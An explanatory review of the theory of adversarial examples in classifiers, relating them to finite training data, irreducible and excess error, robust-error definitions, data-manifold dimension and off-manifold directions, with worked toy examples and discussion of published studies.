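# How Finite Training Data and Irreducible Error Give Rise to Adversarial Samples

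## Adversarial samples, classifier error and its parts

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or a digit from 0 to 9 to an image of a handwritten digit. In machine learning, an algorithm chooses this rule using a training set, a finite list of labeled inputs. The standard theory assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from a data distribution, a fixed but unknown probability distribution over inputs and labels, and that the inputs the classifier receives later follow the same distribution. The classifier's error rate is the probability that it mislabels a new input drawn from this distribution.

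An adversarial sample, also called an adversarial example, is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, even though the correct label hasn't changed. For example, an attacker might change a few pixels in a picture of a handwritten 0 so that the classifier returns a 6, while a person still reads a 0. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) built such an attack against neural networks, the layered classifiers that dominate image recognition. It succeeded 97% of the time and changed on average 4.02% of the input features, which would be about 32 pixels in a 28 by 28 picture. Human subjects still labelled the altered pictures correctly.

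The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured by a chosen distance. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The usual defence is adversarial training, which perturbs the training inputs within the budget to maximise the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the perturbed inputs with their correct labels. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, write this as the min–max problem of finding the parameters θ that minimise E[max ℓ(θ, x̃, y)], where ℓ is the loss, y is the correct label, and x̃ ranges over all inputs within distance ε of the original input x.

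Papernot and colleagues attributed adversarial samples to "imperfections in the training phase". Later authors developed this idea, arguing that a classifier must make some mistakes because it learns from finitely many examples, and that an adversarial sample is one of these ordinary mistakes that someone deliberately searched for. How much this explains depends on which kinds of mistakes the argument covers.

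### The adversarial space

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, explain adversarial samples geometrically by comparing two classifiers. The true classifier, in practice a human annotator, always gives the correct label. The other is a model learned from an incomplete sample of the possible cases, so its boundary between the classes differs slightly from the true one. Inputs between the two boundaries get one label from the human and another from the model, and this region of disagreement is the adversarial space. An attack moves a correctly classified input a short distance into this space. If it moves the input too far, the input crosses both boundaries, the human changes the label too, and the sample is no longer adversarial.

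In statistical terms, the adversarial space is the classifier's error set, which contains every input it gets wrong, including inputs that hardly ever occur. *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning* (Nguyen, Wang and Sinha, 2017) uses a larger region, the "exploitable space", which contains the error set and every point within ε of it. A photograph of a stop sign that the classifier already misreads belongs to both regions, since an attacker can use it as it is. A photograph that the classifier reads correctly, but that lies within ε of a misread one, belongs only to the exploitable space. An attack can therefore start anywhere in the exploitable space, but it must end in the error set. The paper defines robustness as one minus the probability of the exploitable space.

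The idea of comparing two classifiers is older than the text-classification paper. Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, complained that earlier definitions had left out the human. They write f1 for the learned classifier and f2 for an "oracle" that supplies the correct labels, and they count x′ as an adversarial sample for x when three conditions hold:

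- f1(x) ≠ f1(x′), so the machine's answer changes;
- f2(x) = f2(x′), so the oracle's answer does not;
- x and x′ are close by the oracle's own measure of similarity.

The last condition matters because people do not compare images pixel by pixel. For example, they ignore the background when deciding whether a scribble is a 0. The definition must also require that f1 classifies x correctly. Otherwise, in a two-class problem, a small change that corrects f1's mistake would satisfy all three conditions without being an attack.

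Wang and colleagues also assume that the oracle is free of noise, and leave noisy oracles to future work. This limits the picture of two boundaries with a gap between them, which accounts for a learner's mistakes but not for inputs whose label is uncertain even in principle.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, explicitly attribute the gap to a shortage of data. They reason that each class has a real distribution of features, which an algorithm can only approximate from a limited number of training examples. With enough examples, a stable algorithm (one whose output changes little when the data change slightly) could approximate the real distribution to any desired accuracy, but actual training sets are never large enough. On this account, an adversarial sample is an input that belongs to a class but does not fit the learned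 version of it.

Finite training data is a plausible but incomplete explanation for adversarial samples. Every finite sample leaves some difference between the real and the learned distribution, but that difference alone cannot explain why a mistake should lie a few pixels away from an ordinary photograph rather than somewhere remote. In experiments by Grosse and colleagues, a statistical test needed only about 50 adversarial samples to tell them from legitimate data, although the authors note that stronger attacks defeat their detection method. If adversarial samples look unlike ordinary draws, then the mistakes behind them lie where real data is rare, and a larger training set from the same distribution would add few examples there.

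### Irreducible error and excess error

Some inputs have no single correct label. Two patients with identical test results may differ in whether they have the disease, so no rule that uses only the test results can be right about both. The most accurate rule, called the Bayes classifier, picks the most probable label for each input. Its error rate is the irreducible error, or Bayes error. With labels coded as −1 and +1, *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) writes the Bayes classifier as the sign of E[Y | X = x], the average label at x. Lowering the irreducible error requires new input features, because more data and better training do not change it.

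Whatever a classifier's error rate has above this floor is its excess error, the cost of imperfect learning. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split it into three. Let R stand for the error rate, and consider four classifiers:

- b, the Bayes classifier;
- f, the best classifier in the family that the algorithm can choose from;
- e, the member of that family with the fewest mistakes on the training set;
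- h, the classifier that the algorithm actually returns.

Then

R(h) = R(b) + [R(f) − R(b)] + [R(e) − R(f)] + [R(h) − R(e)].

A classifier's error has three parts besides the irreducible error R(b). The approximation error arises when the family of classifiers is too simple, the estimation error when the training set is too small to identify the best member of the family, and the optimisation error when the algorithm does not reach the best fit to the training set.

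In an invented example, a packing plant measures the ripeness of avocados on a scale from 0 to 1, and all readings are equally common. Fruit between 0.4 and 0.9 is usually fit for sale, while fruit below that range is usually too hard and fruit above it too soft. At every reading, one avocado in twenty is an exception for reasons that the sensor does not register. The Bayes classifier labels exactly the fruit between 0.4 and 0.9 as fit for sale and has an error rate of 5%. At any reading where another classifier differs from it, the chance of a mistake is 95% instead of 5%, so each hundredth of the scale classified differently adds 0.9 percentage points to the error rate.

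Now suppose that the plant's software can only learn a cut-off: sell everything above some reading.

| Rule | Error rate | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell from 0.4 to 0.9 (Bayes classifier) | 5% | Irreducible error: 5 points |
| Sell above 0.4 (best possible cut-off) | 14% | Approximation error: 9 points |
| Sell above 0.45 (fewest mistakes on the training fruit) | 18.5% | Estimation error: 4.5 points |
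| Sell above 0.5 (where the search stopped) | 23% | Optimisation error: 4.5 points |

Each part of the error has its own remedy. More training fruit would move the 0.45 towards 0.4, a longer search would move the 0.5 to 0.45, and software that could learn an upper limit as well as a lower one would stop selling the overripe tenth. But the remedies interfere with one another. A richer family of rules lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, because the same amount of data must be used to choose among more candidates. In the simplest bound that Bottou and Bousquet give, for a linear family with d adjustable parameters and n examples, the estimation error is at most a constant times √(d/n), so four times the data halves the bound. According to *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, for any learning algorithm there is some distribution on which its error rate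 approaches the Bayes error arbitrarily slowly, so no guaranteed speed covers every problem.

Many textbooks explain the same trade-off in terms of bias and variance. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, show that this differs from the split into approximation, estimation and optimisation error, although readers often confuse the two. Estimation error contributes to both bias and variance. They also point out that the usual split into bias and variance doesn't hold for every loss, while the split into approximation, estimation and optimisation error does, even when the loss is a simple count of wrong answers. The latter is therefore the one to use for adversarial samples.

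### Two senses of "perfect"

It would be natural to conclude that a perfect classifier has no adversarial samples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, say exactly this. A classifier that predicts the right class for every possible input cannot be manipulated, they observe, so the presence of adversarial samples is a sign that the classifier is "inaccurate on many inputs". The observation is close to a truth by definition. The word "many" is an addition, since one error in the right place is enough for one adversarial sample. (The survey goes on to theorems about how complex a model must be to resist attack, which concern approximation error more than shortage of data.)

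But "perfect" can also mean Bayes-optimal, or having the lowest error rate that the features allow. A Bayes-optimal classifier still errs wherever the classes overlap, as the best avocado rule errs on one fruit in twenty. It can also err on inputs of probability zero, because the error rate is an average over the data distribution and those inputs do not affect it. Papernot and colleagues stress that a classifier can reach 100% accuracy and still misclassify a great deal in regions where the data never fall. An attacker can supply inputs from those regions.

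Even unlimited data and computing power, with a rich enough family of rules, would at best yield a Bayes-optimal classifier. The guarantee against manipulation applies instead to a classifier that is right on every possible input, and no amount of sampling from the data distribution will turn a Bayes-optimal classifier into one. Nguyen and colleagues call a classifier perfect when its robustness is 100%, but such a classifier may still have errors, provided that they lie more than ε away from practically all the data. It is clearer to reserve "perfect" for a classifier that is right on every input.

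### Robust error

Robust error is the probability that an input is misclassified or that an attacker can cause it to be misclassified within the budget. Researchers disagree on what counts as a successful attack. Many require the prediction to change, so that h(x′) ≠ h(x) for some x′ within ε of x. Others require the prediction to be wrong at the perturbed point, so that h(x′) ≠ c(x′), where c is the true classifier. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) uses this stricter definition, as do Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, which compares the definitions at length. It shows that the two coincide if the classifier was right about the original input and no change within the budget alters the correct label. Both conditions are reasonable for tiny changes to clear photographs but can fail badly in other settings.

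Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give an example in which the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the correct label depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Suppose a classifier has learned exactly this rule. Flipping a single bit in one of those positions changes its prediction, so if an attack succeeds whenever it changes the prediction, every input is vulnerable and the robust error is 1. But the flip also changes the correct label, so the classifier is still right about the altered string. If an attack succeeds only when it causes a wrong answer, the robust error is 0. The *SoK* survey's remark that nobody can manipulate a classifier that is always right holds only under this second definition.

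Counting changed predictions can also make a classifier look safer than it is. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" only when every feature on a list is present, with all combinations of features equally likely. If the true list has 4 features and the learned list has 20, their formulas show that an attacker must flip about 10 features on average to change the prediction. The attacker needs at most 5 flips to reach an input on which the prediction is wrong.

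Some authors compare the new prediction with the correct label of the original input, h(x′) ≠ c(x). This suits cases in which the attacker tampers with the measurement and leaves the thing itself alone. An avocado does not ripen because someone has shifted the sensor's reading. It is the definition behind a decomposition by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*: robust error equals ordinary error plus "boundary error", the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within ε of the classifier's decision boundary. The proof takes one line. Every input is either wrong already, and counts towards the ordinary error, or right for the moment, and then it counts only if an attacker can reach a mistake from it. The same reasoning works when success means a wrong answer at the perturbed point:

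robust error = P(x is in the error set) + P(x is not in the error set, but some point within ε of x is).

The packing plant example shows how much the robust error depends on the definition chosen. We ignore the one avocado in twenty that breaks the rule, so the true classifier is "fit from 0.4 to 0.9". The learned cut-off stays at 0.5, and the attacker can shift a reading by at most 0.03. The error set consists of the readings from 0.4 to 0.5 and those above 0.9, which make up 20% of the fruit. The correctly classified readings within reach of it lie in three strips, just below 0.4, just above 0.5 and just below 0.9. Each strip holds 3% of the fruit, so the robust error is 20% + 9% = 29%. If only a changed prediction counts, the figure is 6%, from the strips on either side of the cut-off. If the prediction is compared with the original label, it is 20% + 3% = 23%. Only the 3% just above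 0.5 can be turned into adversarial samples in the strict sense, where the prediction goes from right to wrong and the correct label stays the same.

A classifier with no ordinary error can still have the highest possible robust error when robust error is measured against the original label. Zhang and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The Bayes classifier labels every point correctly, but its robust error is 1 because an allowed perturbation can move any point into a stripe with the opposite label. A classifier that labels every point positive has an ordinary error and a robust error of one half, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error need not have the lowest robust error.

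Zhang and colleagues say their analysis gives "a formal justification for the existence of adversarial examples". They argue that models are vulnerable because much of the data lies close to the decision boundary. That is true, but the identity holds for any classifier and does not explain why the boundary is so close to the data.

### The argument from ordinary error

With these terms in place, the explanation of adversarial samples by ordinary error comes to three claims:

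1. Error is unavoidable.
2. Error regions lie near ordinary inputs.
3. An attacker can find them.

The easiest claim to accept is that error is unavoidable. Finite data leave estimation error, overlapping classes leave irreducible error, and on real problems the two are very unlikely to both be exactly zero. Whether attackers can find the errors is a practical question. Diochnos and colleagues note that their definitions concern only the existence of a nearby mistake, and that finding it may be computationally infeasible. Nguyen and colleagues mention a single misclassified point in a continuous space, which a practical attack might never hit. Against undefended neural networks, attackers have mostly had little difficulty in practice, as the 97% success rate from 2015 suggests.

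The argument depends mainly on the claim that errors lie near ordinary inputs, which does not follow from errors being unavoidable. In the earlier example, all readings on a scale from 0 to 1 are equally common and the budget is 0.03. A classifier that is wrong on exactly 1% of these readings can have a low or high robust error, depending on where its errors are. If its errors are the readings above 0.99, the exploitable space runs from 0.96 to 1 and the robust error is 4%. If the same 1% is split into twenty slivers, each 0.0005 wide and evenly spaced along the scale, no reading is more than 0.025 from an error and the robust error is 100%. Neither the error rate nor its division into irreducible, approximation, estimation and optimisation error shows where the errors are.

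Nguyen and colleagues state conditions under which high accuracy brings robustness. Let a be the error rate. Suppose that the density of the data is at most v wherever the classifier errs, that this density changes by at most K per unit of distance, that the attacker's measure of dissimilarity is at least T times that distance, and that the input space has a total volume of 1. Then robustness is at least 1 − (a + v + Kε/T). With a = 0.01, v = 0.02, K = T = 1 and ε = 0.03, robustness is at least 94%. The bound holds because few data lie where the errors are and the density cannot rise steeply, so few data lie close to the errors either.

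They doubt that natural data meet the condition of gradual change. They argue that in high-dimensional spaces, the data probably leave many pockets of zero density right beside regions full of examples. A classifier tends to do badly in such a pocket because it had no training examples there, so a small step out of the dense region is enough to cause an error.

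## What a finite training set leaves uncovered, and what classifiers do there

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that classifiers tend to fail in pockets of zero density right beside the data. There is a lot of room for such pockets, as a rough count for one dataset shows. CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in 3,072 dimensions. Dividing the range of each number into ten equal steps splits the space into 10^3072 cells, of which the training photographs can occupy at most 50,000.

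Almost all of these cells contain only coloured static, since pixels chosen at random practically never form a picture. Researchers usually assume that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, as the skin of an orange is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. They can estimate the number of dimensions from the distances between neighbouring images, because in a cloud of points spread over d dimensions, the number of points within distance r of any one of them grows like r^d. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a method based on this fact in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* and estimated that the CIFAR-10 manifold has 13 to 26 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they used. They checked the method on artificial dog pictures from an image generator with only ten free inputs,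 and the estimates settled near ten.

Twenty dimensions with ten steps each still make 10^20 cells. Even if no two training photographs shared a cell, only one cell in 2 × 10^15 would contain a photograph. With only two steps per dimension, there would still be about a million cells, or 21 for each photograph.

The figure of 20 is uncertain. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) reports 9, 28 and 32 for CIFAR-10, using three methods. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) estimates the dimension from a trained image generator, and reports that this was more accurate than older statistical methods in controlled tests. Estimates from generators can be much higher. Pope and colleagues put MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at 7 to 13 dimensions,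 while *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. The counting argument holds for all of these figures. At 9 dimensions there would be 20,000 cells for every CIFAR-10 training photograph, and at higher dimensions far more.

### The probability of the unseen

An empty cell matters for ordinary error only if ordinary inputs fall into it. Suppose that there are m cells, that the next input is equally likely to fall into any of them, and that the training set consists of n independent draws. One draw misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/m, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/m)^n. Each of the m cells holds 1/m of the probability. The expected probability of all the unvisited cells together is therefore

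m × (1/m) × (1 − 1/m)^n = (1 − 1/m)^n,

which is close to e^(−n/m) when m is large. It is also the chance that the next input lands in a cell without a training example. For 50,000 examples and ten steps per dimension, it rises from almost nothing to almost everything within three dimensions:

| Dimensions | Cells | Expected probability of unseen cells |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 61% |
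| 6 | 1,000,000 | 95% |
| 20 | 10^20 | 100%, less about 5 parts in 10^16 |

With as many examples as cells, the unseen probability is still 37%, and reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 examples per cell.

In real data, some cells are more likely than others. If cell i has probability p_i, the expected unseen probability after n examples is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^n over all cells. If half of all photographs fell into 100 common cells and the other half were spread over 10^20 rare ones, 50,000 examples would almost certainly land in all the common cells and practically none of the rare ones, so the unseen probability would be about 50%.

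The p_i are unknown for photographs, but the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, does not require them. It is the number of training examples that are alone in their cells, divided by n. Each example is a new draw relative to the other n − 1, and it is alone if none of them fell in its cell. The proportion of examples that are alone therefore estimates the chance that a new draw lands in an unvisited cell. With 100,000 equally likely cells and 50,000 examples, about 30,300 examples would be alone, which gives 61%, matching the table. With cells as fine as those on the 20-dimensional manifold, nearly every photograph would be alone in its cell and the estimate would be close to 100%.

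### Unseen cells, correct labels

By this count, practically every new photograph falls into a cell that contains no training example. Yet Pope and colleagues list a best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 99.37%. This is possible because a classifier doesn't need an example in every cell if the true rule is smooth, with nearby inputs mostly sharing a label and a simple boundary between the classes. A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, for example, has only 3,073 adjustable numbers, and fifty thousand examples can determine these fairly well, however many cells the boundary passes through.

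This objection to the counting argument is right about ordinary error, for which the large number of pixels hardly matters. Pope and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two dog breeds in generated pictures, where they could set the number of free inputs. Pictures with more free inputs (they tried 16, 32, 64 and 128) required more training examples for the same test error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the free inputs fixed at 128, made little difference.

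But a smooth true rule does not guarantee a smooth learned rule. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) gives an example with one input feature, no noise, and a correct answer of +1 everywhere. The training points are evenly spaced between −1 and 1. The classifier is the sign of a sum of sine and cosine waves, with many more waves available than training points, and the learning algorithm chooses the sum that fits every label with the smallest coefficients. The constant function fits perfectly, but fast cosine waves that equal 1 at every training point do too, so the algorithm uses some of each. The resulting curve peaks at the training points, dips below zero right beside them, and stays just above zero over most of the interval.

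Each dip is a small error region. As the number of examples n grows, the error rate can tend to 0 while the robust error tends to 1 for an attacker who can shift the input by about 1/n. This result depends heavily on how strongly the algorithm favours the constant over the waves, and image classifiers are not built this way. Still, the example shows that errors can occur close to the data even when the true function is simple, the input has few dimensions and the labels are correct. Many rules fit a finite training set, and the one the algorithm selects determines the predictions between training points.

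### Where a wrong answer costs nothing

The training loss and the error rate are both averages over the data, so a region of probability zero has no effect on them and a region of low probability has very little. If one photograph in a million falls into a region, being wrong everywhere in it raises a classifier's error rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points. A training set of 50,000 photographs has a 95% chance of containing no example from the region, and a test set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of revealing the mistake.

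The classifier still has to give some answer for images unlike its training photographs, such as static. It computes every answer with the same weights, so the training photographs influence its output on static only indirectly, and the loss does not measure whether that output is right. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) likewise says that training a deep network guarantees nothing in the large regions that the data do not cover.

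The idea that adversarial samples lie in such regions dates back to the first work on them in deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) suggested that adversarial samples form a set of extremely low probability, so test images almost never belong to it. They also suggested that this set is dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so every test image has adversarial samples close by. They called these regions low-probability "pockets". In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned the comparison into a classifier that has to tell positive from negative numbers, and that answers correctly for irrational numbers and wrongly for rational ones. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier's error rate is zero, yet every input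 has errors arbitrarily close to it.

The idea is coherent, but Tanay and Griffin object that it lacks a mechanism, since nobody had explained why a network should learn anything so strange. The idea also has trouble explaining why, as Szegedy and colleagues found, the same perturbation often fooled a second network trained on different images from the same collection. If the pockets depended on which images happened to be in the training set, two separate training sets should produce different pockets. The two training sets have in common the parts of the space that neither covers.

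Tanay and Griffin propose an explanation without pockets, in which the data lie on a thin surface and the classifier's boundary crosses it in the right place. The boundary also extends beyond the surface, where it can tilt and run close to the data. An attacker can then push a sample straight towards the boundary, a direction random noise seldom takes. In their experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation (a small penalty on large weights) let the boundary tilt and gave the strongest adversarial samples. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes something similar in neural networks. After a network was trained on red and blue points arranged like a chessboard on a flat sheet in three dimensions, its boundary stayed close to the sheet, with shallow dimples that took it above the points of one colour and below those of the other.

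### Directions off the data manifold

Some gaps in a training set lie along the data manifold. These are natural inputs that happen to be missing, such as a cat in an unusual pose, and more photographs slowly fill them. Other gaps lie off the manifold and consist of inputs that no camera produces, such as a photograph of a cat with a faint, carefully chosen pattern of static added, so more photographs do not fill them.

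A small example shows how seemingly harmless weights in these directions add up. Suppose one feature, u, determines the correct label, which is positive when u > 0, and all natural inputs have u at least 1 or at most −1. Add 3,052 extra features that are zero in every natural input. A linear classifier that gives u a weight of 1 and each extra feature a weight of 0.5 labels every natural input correctly, because the extra features contribute nothing. But its weight vector has length √(1 + 3,052 × 0.25) ≈ 27.6, so an input with u = 1 is only 1/27.6 ≈ 0.036 from the boundary in ℓ2 distance. Moving the input to the boundary by the shortest route lowers u only to 0.9987, so the correct label does not change. In ℓ∞ distance, changing every feature by about 0.00066 is enough to reach the boundary. If the extra features had zero weight, an attacker would have to lower u by 1.

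Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attribute much of the problem to codimension, the number of input dimensions minus the number of dimensions of the data manifold. A robust classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and the tube has as many dimensions as the whole space even when the manifold has only two. They argue that adversarial samples can therefore exist even when the classifier labels the manifold perfectly. The classifier in the example above has adversarial samples despite an error rate of zero. The claim assumes that every point in the tube has the same label as the nearest point on the manifold. A person would surely agree for a clear photograph with faint static added.

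They also prove a condition under which one simple method is safe. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Draw the ideal boundary midway between the classes, and let r be the smallest distance from any natural input to it. Let δ be the largest distance from any natural input to the nearest training example of its class. The nearest-neighbour classifier is right throughout the tube if

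δ ≤ 2(r − ε).

A perturbed input is within ε of a natural input of its own class, so it is within ε + δ of a training example with the right label. The classes are at least 2r apart, so every example with a wrong label is at least 2r − ε away. The right example is nearer if ε + δ ≤ 2r − ε, which rearranges to the condition δ ≤ 2(r − ε). With r = 1 and ε = 0.5, every natural input must be within 1 of a training example.

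This partly supports the smoothness objection. The codimension does not appear in the condition, so a nearest-neighbour classifier needs no examples off the manifold. It does need dense coverage of the manifold itself, and the number of examples required grows exponentially with the manifold's dimension. On a flat 20-dimensional patch with sides of length 2, the grid that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe needs about 10^13 points for δ = 1. The condition is sufficient and not always necessary, but 50,000 photographs are far too few to meet it.

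Some methods, such as an idealised form of adversarial training, guarantee the right label only within a fixed distance of each training example. These methods can need exponentially more examples. The balls around the examples may cover the whole manifold and still miss most of the tube. For a flat two-dimensional manifold in d dimensions with examples on a grid, the paper's upper bound on the fraction of the tube covered is π/d, which is about 3% in 100 dimensions and 0.6% in 500.

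Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the role of codimension on two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each. Ordinary neural networks became steadily easier to attack as the number of dimensions in the surrounding space increased. A nearest-neighbour classifier got nearly all the same altered inputs right, but the attacks had targeted the networks. On MNIST, an attack designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers did fool one.

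They also found that with 10 dimensions off the circles, 97% of the perturbations pointed within 10 degrees of a direction perpendicular to the manifold, compared with about 41% expected by chance. With 500 such dimensions, the figure was 93%, but almost every random direction would also fall within 10 degrees, so this is not evidence that attacks point off the manifold more often than chance would predict.

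Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, explain why training leaves weight on idle features in small two-layer networks when the data lie on a linear subspace. Training starts from random weights, and each step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of the training inputs, which have no component off the subspace. The part of the weights that points off the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value, and the network's output changes steeply in those directions. If the off-subspace directions make up nearly all the dimensions and half of the neurons are active, the slope is at least about 0.5 with high probability. When these directions far outnumber the neurons, a single small perturbation can change the network's classification of many inputs. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on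 large ones, reduce the effect.

Haldar and colleagues doubt that leftover starting values are the main cause. They argue that, in the same setting, the trained weights eventually grow so large that these values become negligible, so the effect depends on stopping training early and starting with large weights. In their own model, each cluster of data also has a slight random offset in the unused directions, and the network learns to rely on these offsets. The network labels typical new inputs correctly with high probability, but the ℓ∞ change needed to change its label shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two dimensions widens. They conclude that needlessly high image resolution makes a classifier more vulnerable.

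Tanay and Griffin had found otherwise in a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side by interpolation, and the change needed to fool the classifier on 99% of them stayed at about 0.16 per pixel. The results are probably compatible, because a regularised linear classifier is unlikely to put extra weight on pixels that repeat their neighbours. Higher codimension gives an attacker more directions that lead off the data, but the damage depends on how the learning algorithm makes the classifier respond along them.

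### How much of the space a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measure what trained networks do far from the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that raises the network's confidence in the class fastest. They clip the pixel values to the permitted range after each step and stop when the confidence passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times, starting from new noise each time.

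They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ1, λ2, … of the samples along their principal directions, and equals (Σλ)²/Σλ². If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is about 1.5, because one direction dominates. The second estimate compares the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. These distances tend to be more similar in higher dimensions. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples is exponential in the dimension, so for networks it is only a lower bound.

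For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the neighbour estimate was at least 500. Natural images of a single class had a participation ratio of about 10 and a neighbour estimate of about 20. A standard network for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, gave similar results even for a caption of random letters. Most of the samples look like static to a person.

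So networks confidently assign class labels to a huge variety of inputs unlike anything in their training data, as one would expect if training doesn't directly constrain their outputs there. The measured dimensions are harder to interpret. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The samples start as noise, and if the network becomes confident after a tiny adjustment, they are still almost entirely noise, so a score of 3,060 mostly reflects how little they had to change. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it sets everything the network accepts as a cat against only the cat photographs in a collection. A person would accept many other pictures too, including those photographs with a little static added, and that larger set extends in all 3,072 dimensions.

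To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model in which the accepted set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube of side 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each coordinate of the point and of the centre has variance 1/12, so the squared difference between them averages 1/6 per coordinate. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, the point has to cover the whole difference, which gives the first term. The second term is the distance, if any, by which the point overshoots the ellipsoid in the other d directions. With D = 3,072, the first term falls from 509 at d = 20 to 2 at d = 3,060. For ellipsoids of roughly the same volume as the standard network's accepted set, the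 whole expression falls from about 500 to about 50. Two random points in the cube have an average squared distance of 512.

That is a large fall, but it still leaves a typical point in the toy model at a squared distance of 50, well out of an attacker's reach. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 lets each colour value change by 8/255, a squared ℓ2 distance of at most 3. The model therefore explains why accepted sets of higher dimension lie closer, but not why attackers find adversarial samples within such a small budget. Real accepted sets also need not look like ellipsoids.

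The evidence from real networks comes from comparing 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers that differ in robustness. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, was higher where the dimension was lower. Salvatore and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, but the trend in their plots is clear. The participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, still well above the value of 10 for natural images. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the accepted set rose from near zero to about 600, and distances measured from natural images followed the same pattern. In the most robust networks, a few classes with especially low dimension (80 for deer, 133 for dogs) yielded samples that a person could recognise.

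A correlation cannot establish Salvatore and colleagues' conclusion that high dimension is the origin of adversarial samples and that robustness requires lowering it. Adversarial training might make networks robust and shrink their accepted sets as a by-product, and no experiment in the study lowers the dimension directly to test whether robustness follows. The link between distance and robustness is also partly true by definition, because a network is robust when its other classes are far from each image. One of the 18 networks reached a robust accuracy of 43% with participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can be fairly robust even with a very high dimension. The results also don't suggest that a shortage of photographs is the cause, since more photographs would add no examples of static.

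### Statistical tests for adversarial samples

If attacks push inputs off the data manifold, adversarial samples should differ statistically from ordinary data. Grosse and colleagues looked for this difference with a two-sample test, which checks whether two batches of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. They applied it to handwritten digits, Android apps (some of them malware) and medical measurements from cancer patients and healthy people. For most attacks and classifiers, batches of 10 to 100 adversarial samples were enough for the test to reject a common distribution in all 200 repetitions. When the batches contained legitimate data, the test accepted a common distribution about 95% of the time.

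The test failed to detect an attack on decision trees that changed an average of one pixel per digit, even with 500 samples. By the distance measure behind the test, the altered digits were no further from the training data than ordinary test digits were (0.100 against 0.105), although the classifier got them wrong. Blurred digits, which were not designed to fool a classifier, scored 1.021, compared with 0.603 for a strong attack on a neural network. The test detects unusual inputs, so it can flag inputs that aren't adversarial and miss adversarial ones that aren't unusual. The medical data had only five features, so high codimension can explain little of the test's success there.

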